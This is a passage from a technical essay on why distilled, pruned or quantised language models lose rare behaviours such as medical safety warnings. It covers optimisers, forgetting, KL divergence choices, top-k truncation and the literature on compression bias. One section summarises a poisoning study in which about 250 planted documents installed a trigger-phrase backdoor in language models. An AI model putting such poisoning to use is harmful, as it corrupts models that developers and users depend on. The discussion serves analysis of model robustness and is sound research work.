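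The benefit of Adam-like methods also depends on how quickly frequencies fall from common items to rare ones. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analysed a model that predicts each word from the one before. In ordinary text, the $k$-th most common word has a frequency of roughly $1/k$. Gradient descent then needs a number of steps that grows almost in proportion to the size of the vocabulary, while for sign descent the number grows with the square root, a hundredfold reduction at common vocabulary sizes. If frequencies fall more steeply than $1/k$, gradient descent no longer needs more steps for a bigger vocabulary, and sign descent scales worse. Both results concern the average loss, however, and if the distribution is steep enough, gradient descent can reach a low average without having learned the rarest words.

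Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, goes further than Adam by treating each layer's update as a matrix and giving all its independent directions equal strength. A direction that encodes a rare fact then moves as far as one that encodes a common fact. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a model with 160 million parameters on biographies of more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. SGD, Adam and Muon all did well on the most frequent people, but SGD did poorly on the rarest, Adam did better, and Muon did much better than Adam. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) found that Muon learned both rare and frequent words in children's stories faster than SGD or Adam. A frequency threshold measured with one optimiser might therefore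 be lower with another.

### Telling delay from a capacity limit

Training the student for longer can show whether a behaviour is only delayed, because a student that eventually learns it had enough capacity all along. To test for a capacity limit, researchers can train a larger student on the same data. In the biography experiments, longer training did not help but larger models did, which suggests that delay alone was not the cause.

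Forgetting complicates both tests. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the training of partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Each time a passage appeared, the model gave the facts in it a higher probability, but the gain faded as ordinary training continued. Chang and colleagues extrapolated this decline to estimate how long a gain would take to disappear. If a fact's appearances are further apart than that, its probability never builds up enough for the model to produce it, however long training lasts.

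Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, derive a similar cut-off from a very simple model. At each step, an item moves towards its fully learned strength if it appears, and then everything loses a share $d$ of its strength. On average, an item with frequency $f$ settles at

$$\frac{f}{f + f^*}, \qquad f^* = \frac{d}{(1-d)\,\eta}$$

of full strength. An item a thousand times rarer than $f^*$ stays at about 0.1%, and more training doesn't change that. The model contains no capacity limit at all, so a student can fail the test of longer training even when it has plenty of room.

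Longer training can worsen a model's recall of facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter Llama model through 100 passes over the same documents. Its recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although its loss on the documents never rose. Across the models in the study, gains on rarely mentioned people and places were small and short-lived, and the models never learned about some of them.

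A test at the end of training can also miss forgetting. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a single copy of a document initially left a much stronger trace in an OLMo 2 model if it appeared early in training, when the learning rate was high, than if it appeared late. Later training then overwrote most of the early trace, so early and late documents were about equally detectable in the finished model, as if it had forgotten nothing. A developer who wants to know whether a student ever learned a behaviour should therefore test for it at several points during training.

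Success with a larger student is also ambiguous, because the larger student may simply learn faster or keep more of what it learns between examples. Chang and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion.

| Why the student lacks the behaviour | Longer training on the same inputs | Larger student, same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | No change | No change |
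| Slow learning | Learns it eventually | May learn it sooner |
| Forgetting between examples | Little or no change | May learn it |
| Too little capacity | No change | Learns it |

The last two rows look similar, but a developer can tell them apart by changing the spacing of the examples without changing their frequency, as Huang and colleagues did, or by changing the batch size. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimated time until a fact disappeared fell by a factor of dozens. Neither change affects the most a network could store, so if either one restores the behaviour, forgetting was at least part of the problem.

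### What 250 planted documents can teach

Some behaviours are easy to instil even when they are very rare in the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, but 100 were not. About 250 worked for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Further training on ordinary text slowly weakened another planted behaviour that they tested.

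Models learned the planted behaviour from 250 documents, while a small model learned almost nothing from 3,000 repetitions of a biography. The two studies don't address each other, so the explanation here is an inference. The difference arose partly because the planted behaviour made up more than twice as large a share of the training data as any one biography. All 250 documents taught the same rule, and together they contained about 420,000 tokens. The 3,000 repetitions of one biography came to about 320,000 tokens, in a training run about twice as long as that of the 13-billion-parameter model. The model that failed on the biographies was also far smaller, which raised its frequency threshold.

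The rest of the answer is probably that the rule takes few bits to store relative to its loss gap. A stored bit of a biography lowers the loss by at most one bit each time the biography comes up. A rule about a phrase can lower it by much more, because the rule affects all the text that follows the phrase. For illustration, if the rule takes 100 bits to store and lowers the loss by half a bit on each of 600 tokens, it saves 300 bits per document, or three for every bit stored. The phrase was also easy to recognise, so the rule did not conflict with what the network had to learn about similar-looking ordinary text.

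The near-constant number of documents fits a minimum number of examples better than a capacity threshold, presumably because the rule was valuable enough to be above that threshold in all of these models. Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and 250 documents worked every time. A threshold based on frequency would have required four times as many documents for the longest runs as for the shortest. The comparison across model sizes does not rule out a capacity threshold by itself, because larger models mostly received proportionally more text. If the threshold frequency falls as model size to the power $-1.15$, as Gu and colleagues measured, the number of documents needed would fall only as size to the power $-0.15$. The largest model would then need about a third fewer documents than the smallest, which is close to constant.

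If a safety behaviour took as little capacity as this rule, and the inputs where it applied were as easy to recognise, a few hundred examples might be enough to teach it to a student. But if the behaviour matters on only one input in ten million, a random sample would need about 2.5 billion inputs to include 250 examples. Most safety behaviours also lack a fixed phrase that marks the inputs where they apply.

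### Rare inputs made of common features

A behaviour that the training inputs never call for can survive, because capacity goes to features rather than whole behaviours. Suppose a patient asks the medical assistant about taking two particular sedatives together, and no training input mentions both. The student has learned from common questions that each drug slows breathing, and that it should warn people against combining drugs with the same dangerous effect. The warning then follows from features that everyday inputs maintain, so the student needs no separate feature for this pair of drugs.

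Suppose a patient with arthritis writes that they take their methotrexate every day. Arthritis patients normally take this drug once a week, and taking it daily can be fatal. But the message resembles many harmless ones about daily tablets, which would usually get a reassuring reply. To warn the patient, the student needs a feature that separates methotrexate from those other drugs, and perhaps only a handful of training inputs help it learn that feature.

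The same distinction appears in Gao and colleagues' model when items share parameters. How much of each direction survives then depends on its support, meaning how often and how strongly all the training inputs together use it. Support replaces $f$ in the formula. If $f^*$ is one in 10,000, a direction with a support of 0.01 settles at 99% of full strength, and one with a support of one in ten million settles at 0.1%. A linear model can therefore handle an input it has never seen if that input combines well-supported directions. If the right answer depends on a direction that hardly any other input uses, the model will have lost most of that direction.

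In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) observed a language model losing a distinction of this sort. They trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it continued "Sue cried because" with "she". Early in training, it preferred "she" in 94% of such tests. A few thousand steps later, it nearly always preferred "he", the more common pronoun overall, although the data still contained evidence for the rule. It still handled "Tom cried because" perfectly, so it had kept the sentence pattern and lost only the exception to its default. Similarly, a student that has lost the methotrexate feature could still give good answers about every drug that people do take daily.

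The rule survived in all nine of Li and Sreedhar's training runs on children's stories, where examples of it are much more frequent than in web text. Among the public Pythia models, the smallest lost the rule most completely, and the collapse had disappeared by 410 million parameters. Frequency doesn't fully explain the loss, though. When Li and Sreedhar added supporting examples to the web text, at up to three times their density in the stories, no run recovered the rule in a way that passed the study's controls.

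The optimiser also affects whether a network finds the features that rare and common inputs share. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) gave a small linear network the same task in seven input formats and seven output formats, and trained it on only 14 of the 49 combinations. The network could solve the task by translating every input into a common internal form, but it was also large enough to memorise each combination separately. With SGD, it found the common form and gave correct answers on all 49 combinations. With a simplified version of Muon, it learned the 14 equally well but failed on the other 35. Similarly, a two-layer transformer generalised to related new data when trained with SGD, but not with full Muon. So Muon, which learns rarely shown items fastest, may be a worse choice for inputs that never appear in training.

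## What the distillation loss rewards and what narrow students lose

A behaviour's contribution to the distillation loss depends on its frequency and its loss gap, and the developer influences both. The choice of training text determines how often the behaviour comes up. The choice of loss function determines how the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities is measured, and therefore how large the gap is. Two students with the same teacher and the same capacity could therefore lose different behaviours.

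### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Most distillation losses use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions by averaging the logarithm of their ratio. Forward KL takes this average over the teacher's probabilities, $T(y)$, and reverse KL takes it over the student's, $S(y)$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(T \| S) = \sum_y T(y) \ln \frac{T(y)}{S(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(S \| T) = \sum_y S(y) \ln \frac{S(y)}{T(y)}$$

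Suppose people often ask the medical assistant about sleeping tablets. In 1% of its answers the teacher adds a warning not to drink alcohol with them, while the student does so in only 0.01%. Counting all other answers as one, the forward KL is

$$0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{0.0001} + 0.99 \ln \frac{0.99}{0.9999} \approx 0.0362$$

and the reverse KL is

$$0.0001 \ln \frac{0.0001}{0.01} + 0.9999 \ln \frac{0.9999}{0.99} \approx 0.0095$$

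Forward KL weights the missing warning by the teacher's 1%, while reverse KL weights it by the student's 0.01%. Almost all of the reverse KL loss of 0.0095 therefore comes from the student giving the other answers slightly too often. The gap between the two losses grows as the student's probability of giving the warning falls. The last two columns of the table show the size of the gradient on the warning's logit, which is how strongly training pushes the warning's probability back up.

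| Student's probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0141 | 0.0067 | 0.0090 | 0.0023 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0362 | 0.0095 | 0.0099 | 0.00046 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0822 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.000009 |

If the student never gives the warning, the forward KL is infinite, but the reverse KL is only 0.0101. Reverse KL also gives almost no gradient to restore the warning. *$D^2$-OPD* (2026), a paper on distilling language models, uses forward KL for this reason.

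Reverse KL penalises the student more than forward KL does for giving answers that the teacher avoids. If the teacher recommends a dangerous dose with probability 0.0001 and the student does so with probability 0.01, the reverse KL is 0.0362 and the forward KL is 0.0095. These values swap if the teacher's probability is 0.01 and the student's is 0.0001. Which direction is safer therefore depends on whether the student has to say something rare or avoid saying something harmful.

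Developers often choose reverse KL for small students. Forward KL requires the student to match all of the teacher's unlikely answers. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes this as inherently hard for a model with limited capacity. It also cautions that reverse KL can stay low when the student matches the less likely answers poorly. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that reverse KL ignores groups of likely teacher answers if the student never produces them.

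The choice of loss matters only where student and teacher differ. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, point out that the two losses have nearly equal gradients when the student is already close to its teacher. A student with plenty of capacity can reach the same result with either loss, but one that can't match its teacher has to make errors, and the loss determines which kinds it penalises least.

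Zucchet and Linderman measured this through entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more answers. They proved that once training with forward KL has converged, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the remaining KL divergence. A small student is therefore too spread out and gives some probability to answers its teacher would hardly ever produce. In their toy model, reverse KL usually made the student more concentrated than its teacher, but made it less concentrated when the task was far too hard for it. When they distilled larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters on maths problems, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it with every teacher. These results support the general tendency, but average entropy doesn't show which rare answers survived, so they don't test whether a student keeps any particular warning.

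### Temperature

A teacher's very small probabilities can contain useful information and still have almost no effect on the loss. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that has a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 it is the other way round. To make such differences count, they divide every logit by a temperature $t$ before converting the logits into probabilities:

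$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}$$

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. It also shrinks the gradients by a factor of about $t^2$, so Hinton and colleagues multiply the loss by $t^2$.

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the teacher's probability of giving the alcohol warning from 1% to 9.1%, and the student's from 0.01% to 1%. After the compensation, the forward KL rises from 0.036 to 0.50. If the two models differ on a common answer, with the teacher at 50% and the student at 40%, the loss is about 0.020 at both temperatures. The missing warning therefore adds less than twice as much loss as this common mismatch at temperature 1, but about 24 times as much at temperature 2.

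At very high temperatures, the loss approaches the squared difference between the teacher's and the student's logits, so every answer counts equally, however unlikely. But a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, and most of them are irrelevant in any given context. Hinton and colleagues add that the teacher's training hardly constrains its lowest logits, so these could be mostly noise.

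Their smallest students did better with less emphasis on these logits. When a digit classifier had at least 300 units per hidden layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. A developer who tunes the temperature of a very small student for average accuracy may therefore choose a setting that gives less weight to rare answers.

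### Rare answers and rare inputs

The teacher rarely gives the alcohol warning in response to a common question, whereas it warns about the lethal drug combination almost every time someone asks the rare question that calls for it. If the teacher gives this second warning with probability 99% and the student with probability 1%, forward and reverse KL are both 4.5, more than a hundred times the forward KL for the alcohol warning. But if the question makes up one input in a million, the drug-combination warning adds only 0.0000045 to the average loss. If one input in a thousand is about sleeping tablets, the alcohol warning adds eight times as much.

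Raising the temperature to 2 increases the loss on the rare question from 4.5 to 7.5, which hardly makes up for a frequency of one in a million. What matters for a rare input is how often it appears among the prompts. Zucchet and Linderman write the objective in a form that separates this from the other choices:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)} \Big[ \sum_k d\big(T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}), \, S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big) \Big]$$

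Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the text that follows it, $y_{<k}$ is the part of that text before token $k$, and $d$ is the divergence. The teacher generates $y$ in off-policy distillation, and the student generates it in on-policy distillation. In both cases the developer chooses the prompt distribution $D$. Even an on-policy student trains only on prompts drawn from $D$, so if none of them mentions the lethal combination, the student gets no direct training in warning about it.

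On-policy training changes what a student learns from a rare prompt. If the student starts to reassure a patient who takes methotrexate every day, the teacher's probabilities for the next few words may steer it back towards a warning. In off-policy training, the student would train only on the teacher's good answer, so it wouldn't learn to recover from its own bad start. But on-policy training uses only text the student generates, so a student that never starts a warning isn't trained to finish one.

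How much the student learns from its own text depends on how much of the teacher's distribution it receives. In some methods, it receives only the teacher's probability for the token it has just produced. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) proves that, for students that may be unable to reproduce the teacher, this can require far more training text than providing the full distribution at each step, because the student doesn't receive the teacher's probability for a token until it produces that token. If the student gives the alcohol warning once in 10,000 answers, it would take 10,000 answers, on average, for it to receive the teacher's higher probability for the warning. In text written by the teacher, the warning appears once in a hundred answers.

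Liu and colleagues also showed that common on-policy losses can favour the worse of two students. In their example, the worse student often reaches a situation that the better one would handle badly but would almost never reach. If training compares the two on text from the worse student, the better one looks worse. This could matter for a student too small to handle a dangerous topic well. Its best policy might be to decline at the start, but the loss could penalise that policy for mistakes late in conversations it would never have. Liu and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to situations that the student being evaluated would seldom reach.

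### Keeping only the teacher's top probabilities

*Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing a teacher's full probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. Many developers therefore keep only the $k$ most likely tokens at each position, which can remove a rare answer from the training signal.

Anshumann and colleagues worked out what happens when a student trains on such a list with forward KL. Let $m$ be the teacher's total probability for the tokens on the list. The gradient on a token's logit is

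$$m\,S(y) - T(y)$$

if the token is on the list, and $m\,S(y)$ if it is not. The gradient is zero everywhere only if the student gives each token on the list $T(y)/m$ and all other tokens nothing. If the list covers 95% of the teacher's probability, the student learns to make those tokens about 5% too likely. It also learns never to begin the alcohol warning if the warning's first token has a probability of 1% and misses the list. The loss does more than fail to reward the warning here, since it penalises the student whenever it gives the warning any probability.

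The students had 300 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens, with a teacher of 3 billion parameters. The calibration error in the table measures how far a student's confidence was from its accuracy.

| Teacher probabilities used | Loss on text | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top 3 | 3.04 | 10.6% |
| Top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
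| Top 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| All | 2.75 | 0.7% |
| About 12, sampled at random | 2.75 | 0.8% |

Students trained on fewer than about 25 of the teacher's top tokens did worse than students trained without a teacher. For the last row, the researchers drew tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities, so a token with a probability of 1% received 1% of the weight on average. For a 300-million-parameter model, the gradient from this sampling differed in direction by 4 degrees from the gradient computed with the teacher's full distribution, compared with 58 degrees when using the top 12 tokens.

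Random sampling works for a rare answer if the student is trained on many similar questions, because some of the samples will include the answer. In any one context, a sample of 50 draws will miss a token with a probability of 1% about 60% of the time. This hardly matters for the lethal drug combination, because the teacher is almost certain to warn about it, so the warning's tokens will usually be at the top of the list. Truncation is mainly a danger to rare answers, and whether the student learns to handle rare inputs still depends on which prompts are used in training.

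With reverse KL, truncation can cause the opposite error. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (Huang and Wei, 2026) examines a common on-policy method that takes the teacher's top $k$ tokens and rescales both models' probabilities on them to sum to 1. The loss then doesn't depend on how much probability the student gives to all other tokens, called the tail. In all three pairs of models trained with $k = 16$, the student's tail probability rose steadily. For one Qwen student, accuracy on a maths test fell from above 70% at checkpoints with almost no tail probability to below 20% at those with about 70%. The problem appeared when the teacher was much more capable than the student and $k$ was 64 or less.

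Huang and Wei solve this by treating the whole tail as one extra token, so that the student learns how much probability belongs there. In a direct comparison, this raised the same Qwen student's final score on the test from 69% to 78%. But the student can't learn from the extra token which unlikely answers the teacher prefers. In their gradient formula, every tail token has the same ratio of teacher to student probability, so the loss doesn't favour a sensible warning in the tail over nonsense. Anshumann and colleagues tried a similar token with forward KL, but it recovered only part of the lost performance.

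Zucchet and Linderman note that some methods use the student's top tokens instead of the teacher's. This seems worse for a behaviour that is already disappearing, because an answer the student has almost stopped giving will not be among its top tokens.

### Biased and incomplete teachers

So far the teacher has known the right answer, but a teacher can also be bad at rare cases and pass this on. Kim (2025), in *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher*, studied image classifiers trained on data with many pictures of some classes and few of others. Kim divides the classes into common, medium and rare groups and splits the forward KL into two parts:

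$$\mathrm{KL}(T \| S) = \mathrm{KL}(T_{\text{groups}} \| S_{\text{groups}}) + \sum_G T_G \; \mathrm{KL}(T_{\text{within } G} \| S_{\text{within } G})$$

The first part compares the total probabilities that the two models give to each group. The second part compares how they divide the probability within each group, and is weighted by $T_G$, the teacher's probability for that group. If the teacher underestimates rare classes, the student therefore copies the low total and also gets less training in telling those classes apart.

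In one experiment, the largest class had 100 times as many training pictures as the smallest. The test set had equal numbers of each.

| Model | Accuracy on the rarest third of classes | Accuracy on all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| Student without a teacher | 4.7% | 30.6% |
| Student after ordinary distillation | 3.4% | 31.4% |
| Student with Kim's loss | 10.5% | 36.2% |

Ordinary distillation improved the student's average accuracy but made it worse on rare classes. Kim's loss corrects the teacher's group totals and gives the three groups equal weight in the second part of the loss. A network of the same size, trained with Kim's loss on the same pictures, reached 10.5% accuracy on the rare classes, compared with 3.4% under ordinary distillation, so neither a lack of capacity nor a lack of examples explains the lower figure. With a different student architecture, though,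 ordinary distillation raised accuracy on the rare classes from 4.7% to 5.6%, and it also helped on a larger dataset with less extreme imbalance.

A teacher may also be unable to learn part of the task. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse a model in which the correct answers depend on a factor that the teacher cannot represent. They prove that making this factor more important increases the student's true error but leaves its imitation error unchanged. A student can therefore have a very low distillation loss and still do badly at the task.

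This suggests that imitation error can distinguish the two kinds of failure. A small student that lacks capacity will keep a high imitation error, but a student can imitate its teacher well and still fail if the teacher lacks the behaviour. For a very rare behaviour, though, averages would not reveal the failure, so a developer would have to test both teacher and student directly on the rare inputs.

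Soft targets may discourage rare features in a student that has room for them. Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, trained 20 small image classifiers on ordinary labels and another 20 on a larger teacher's probabilities. The networks trained on labels had many features that were active on only a few images, and used 71 features per image. The distilled networks had fewer of these rare features and used about 60 per image, almost the same as the teacher's 59. Both sets of networks had the same architecture, so the difference must come from the training targets.

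Kang and Kim regard this as an improvement, because the distilled networks classified images better and the missing features may have been quirks of individual images. Their method kept only the 50 directions along which each network's last hidden layer varied most, so it would probably have missed an extremely rare feature in either set. The results show that distillation tends to favour reusable features, but not whether it would preserve a useful rare one.

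### Theory of low-capacity students

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, give a simple formula for what a limited student can learn. Their teacher and student are linear classifiers, which multiply each property of an input by a weight and add up the results. Let $w_*$ be the teacher's weights and $w_0$ the student's at the start of training. The student ends up with

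$$\hat{w} = w_0 + P(w_* - w_0)$$

The difference $w_* - w_0$ is everything the student would have to learn. $P$ keeps only the part that the training inputs reveal and that lies within the set of weights available to the student. The student's weights don't change in directions that no training input touches or that the student can't represent.

The formula doesn't show which behaviours a student drops first. The researchers fix the available weights before training, so training can't change how the student's capacity is divided. How often an input appears also has no effect, because a single input reveals a direction as fully as many do.

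A small example suggests that the formula needs a further condition, because frequency matters when two inputs compete for the same limited parameters. Suppose the teacher gives two inputs scores of 2 and −2, equivalent to probabilities of 88% and 12%, but the student has to give both the same score. The formula puts the student's score at 0, halfway between the teacher's. But if the first input is 99 times as common as the second, the average loss is lowest at 1.93. The student then gives both inputs a probability of 87%, which is nearly right for the common input and badly wrong for the rare one.

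Dang and colleagues also tested how to choose among several teacher answers to the same question. They compared an existing method, which picks the answer already most likely under the student, with picking the least likely one. They used maths problems and students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After five passes over the data, the smallest student did at least as well on all ten benchmarks when trained on the likely answers as on the unlikely ones, while the largest did better on nine of the ten when trained on the unlikely ones.

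They attribute the difference to capacity. It may also reflect other differences between the models, since the largest student came from a newer generation of Qwen and was much better at maths with either kind of data. If the finding is right, though, a developer who selects data to maximise a small student's average score will tend to choose answers close to those the student already gives. Where the teacher adds a warning only sometimes, this selection would remove the answers that could teach the student to give it.

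### Sarkar and Deka's minimum width

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, predict how many features a narrow student loses. A small student's distillation loss often stops falling well above zero, at a level they call a loss floor. They argue that the floor exists because the student's hidden layers have too few dimensions to represent all the teacher's features.

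Their teacher has $F$ features, each inactive on a share $\alpha$ of inputs. Using results on recovering sparse signals from a few measurements, they estimate that each dimension can hold

$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha) \ln \frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

features. A student of width $d$ then keeps the $d \cdot g(\alpha)$ most important features, and its loss can't fall below

$$L^* = \sum_{i \, > \, d \, g(\alpha)} I_i \, \mathbb{E}[x_i^2]$$

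where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $x_i$ its activation. To keep every feature, the student needs a width of $F/g(\alpha)$, which has the same form as the critical width in Guo and colleagues' toy networks.

The bound rests on three assumptions:

- The teacher's features are sparse, meaning that each is usually inactive.
- The student gives its dimensions to features in order of importance.
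- The student's hidden layer is the main bottleneck.

The formula for $g$ works only for sparse features. It gives at least 2.7 features per dimension at any value of $\alpha$, and it becomes infinite for features that are always active, although the paper gives a value of 1 for that case. Sarkar and Deka acknowledge that they have not proved the bound for networks with many layers, where a feature missing from one layer could reappear in another.

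The first test of the formula used the ReLU toy model in 48 configurations, with 10, 20 or 40 features, four levels of sparsity, and teachers of three to ten dimensions. Each configuration included students of every width up to the teacher's, trained with 20 random starts. The predicted and measured floors had a correlation of 0.93, so the formula ranked them well.

The formula was much worse at predicting the size of the floors. The abstract reports a median accuracy above 93%, but the main text gives a mean error of 93.9% over 140 data points. The two figures may cover different cases, since the formula predicts a floor above zero in exactly 140 of the 312 combinations of configuration and student width. In the rest it predicts zero, which counts as accurate whenever the student has room for everything. At the highest level of sparsity, where the paper reports its best accuracy, the formula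 predicts zero in 74 of 78 cases. Sarkar and Deka explain the poor fit by saying that the formula overestimates the floors and gives an upper bound. But their theorem presents it as a lower bound, which no student should be able to beat.

Next they distilled Pythia-410M, whose hidden layers are 1,024 dimensions wide. To count its features, they trained sparse autoencoders on three of its layers. In the middle one, they found 28,665 features, which were inactive on 99.2% of tokens on average. This gives a minimum width of 1,065. They then trained students of five widths, all with 24 layers like the teacher. In the table, the predicted extra loss is $L^*$ multiplied by 8.97, a factor they fitted to the results. The measured extra loss is the student's loss minus the widest student's loss.

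| Width | Parameters | Features predicted lost | Loss floor (nats per token) | Predicted extra loss | Measured extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 25,219 | 1.320 | 0.713 | 0.734 |
| 256 | 45 million | 21,773 | 1.008 | 0.359 | 0.422 |
| 512 | 127 million | 14,881 | 0.733 | 0.100 | 0.147 |
| 768 | 247 million | 7,989 | 0.652 | 0.014 | 0.066 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 1,097 | 0.586 | 0.001 | 0 |

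The prediction is close for the narrowest student, but at width 768 the measured extra loss is almost five times as large as predicted.

The widest student has the same shape as the teacher, so copying the teacher's weights would bring its loss to zero. Its floor of 0.586 therefore can't come from its width or architecture, although Sarkar and Deka call it an architectural baseline. Short training is a more likely cause. The students trained on about half a billion tokens, while Anshumann and colleagues used 10 billion for students with 300 million parameters. Short training may also explain some of the narrower students' loss, though training the narrowest one for a third longer lowered its floor by only 2.8%.

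The main evidence for the theory is that a linear function of $L^*$ explains 99.3% of the variation in the five floors. This is a weak test, because the function has two free constants and the five points all fall steadily. Sarkar and Deka also fit a simple power law of width, with three free constants, which explains 99.8%. In that fit, the part of the loss that doesn't depend on width is only 0.13, so the data don't determine how much of the floor is due to width. The experiment also can't separate a shortage of dimensions from a shortage of parameters for computing features, because the narrowest student has less than a twentieth of the widest one's parameters.

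The formula predicts that a student with a width of 128 loses about 25,000 features, but Sarkar and Deka did not check which of the teacher's features were missing from the student. They assumed that the student drops the least important features first, but a floor that rises as students get narrower would also fit features being dropped in many other orders.

Another difficulty is that the importance measure used for Pythia ranks a rare feature low unless it is very strong. The measure is the feature's mean squared activation, which is its frequency times its average squared size when active. It doesn't include how much the model's output would change without the feature, so a weak, rare feature that triggers a vital warning would rank near the bottom. The rarest features aren't ranked at all, because the count excludes any that are active on at most one token in 100,000.

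Finally, Sarkar and Deka tested whether a linear probe could still read six concepts from the students' activations: whether a text was in French, contained code, asked a question, or concerned sports, law or medicine. Even at a width of 128, the probes' accuracy differed from that on the teacher by only 1.3 percentage points on average. They conclude that the student keeps broad concepts but loses many fine details. The probes support the claim about broad concepts, but such concepts are easy to recognise from a text's general vocabulary, and a probe can succeed even if the student doesn't use the information. None of the six concepts was a rare behaviour. Sarkar and Deka name probing individual features as a key next step.

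## What pruned, quantised and distilled models lose in practice

Developers can also shrink a network after training it. Pruning limits the network's capacity by removing some of its parameters, either single weights or whole layers. Quantisation keeps all the parameters but limits capacity by storing each one with fewer bits.

The theory of marginal value applies less directly to pruning than to a student that learns from scratch, because deleting weights from a finished network damages whatever depended on them. The network can redistribute its remaining capacity only if training continues.

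### Images on which pruned networks disagree

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers without pruning and 30 more at each level of pruning. They removed the smallest weights gradually during training so that the remaining weights could adjust. They counted a test image as affected by pruning if the most common answer among the pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the unpruned ones. Using 30 networks in each group reduced the risk of mistaking chance differences between training runs for effects of pruning.

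On ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 object classes, removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%. The most common answer changed on about 10% of the test images, and accuracy on 637 classes changed significantly more or less than average. The losses were concentrated in fewer classes than the gains. Most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of training images, so class frequency can't explain much of the difference between classes.

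The affected images were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly. When 85 people examined a sample of images, they judged that 20% of the affected ones had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and that 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. Many of the affected images therefore had no clear right answer, so a changed prediction on them is weak evidence that the pruned networks had lost something useful.

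Hooker and colleagues also concluded that quantisation harms classes less unevenly than heavy pruning does. But at the same average accuracy, 76.46%, one 8-bit format significantly shifted 119 classes and 30% pruning shifted 68. At the significance level they used, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear to shift by chance.

The follow-up study, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), is more directly relevant to rare behaviours. Its networks judged whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures, while blond people not labelled male made up 14%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate of wrongly classifying men as blond rose by 50%, compared with 6% for everyone else. The researchers concluded that compression "cannibalizes performance on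 low-frequency attributes" to preserve the average.

Their other error rates complicate this conclusion. The pruned figures below follow from the relative increases they report.

| Error | Men, unpruned | Men, pruned | Others, unpruned | Others, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond person called blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond person missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |

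The 50% rise is an increase of less than half a percentage point. A network that had become worse at recognising blond men would miss more of them, and pruning raised the miss rate more for the common group. The networks already missed 63% of blond men before any pruning, so a shortage of parameters was probably not the main reason for those misses. The results for age fit the original claim better. Most of the pictures show young people, and errors rose by 21% for them and by 36% for older people.

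Later work found that much of the harm was avoidable. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) used the same photographs and the same type of network, but trained for longer and chose the weights to remove across the whole network instead of layer by layer. Most of its networks also learned 40 attributes at once. The paper measured bias by how far a network exaggerated links between attributes and groups such as men or young people. With 90% to 95% of their weights removed, the networks were slightly more accurate than the unpruned ones and showed no significant increase in bias. Bias rose noticeably only between 95% and 99.5%. This fits the idea that uneven damage begins when capacity becomes scarce, although careful pruning can delay that point considerably.

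### Rare facts after compression

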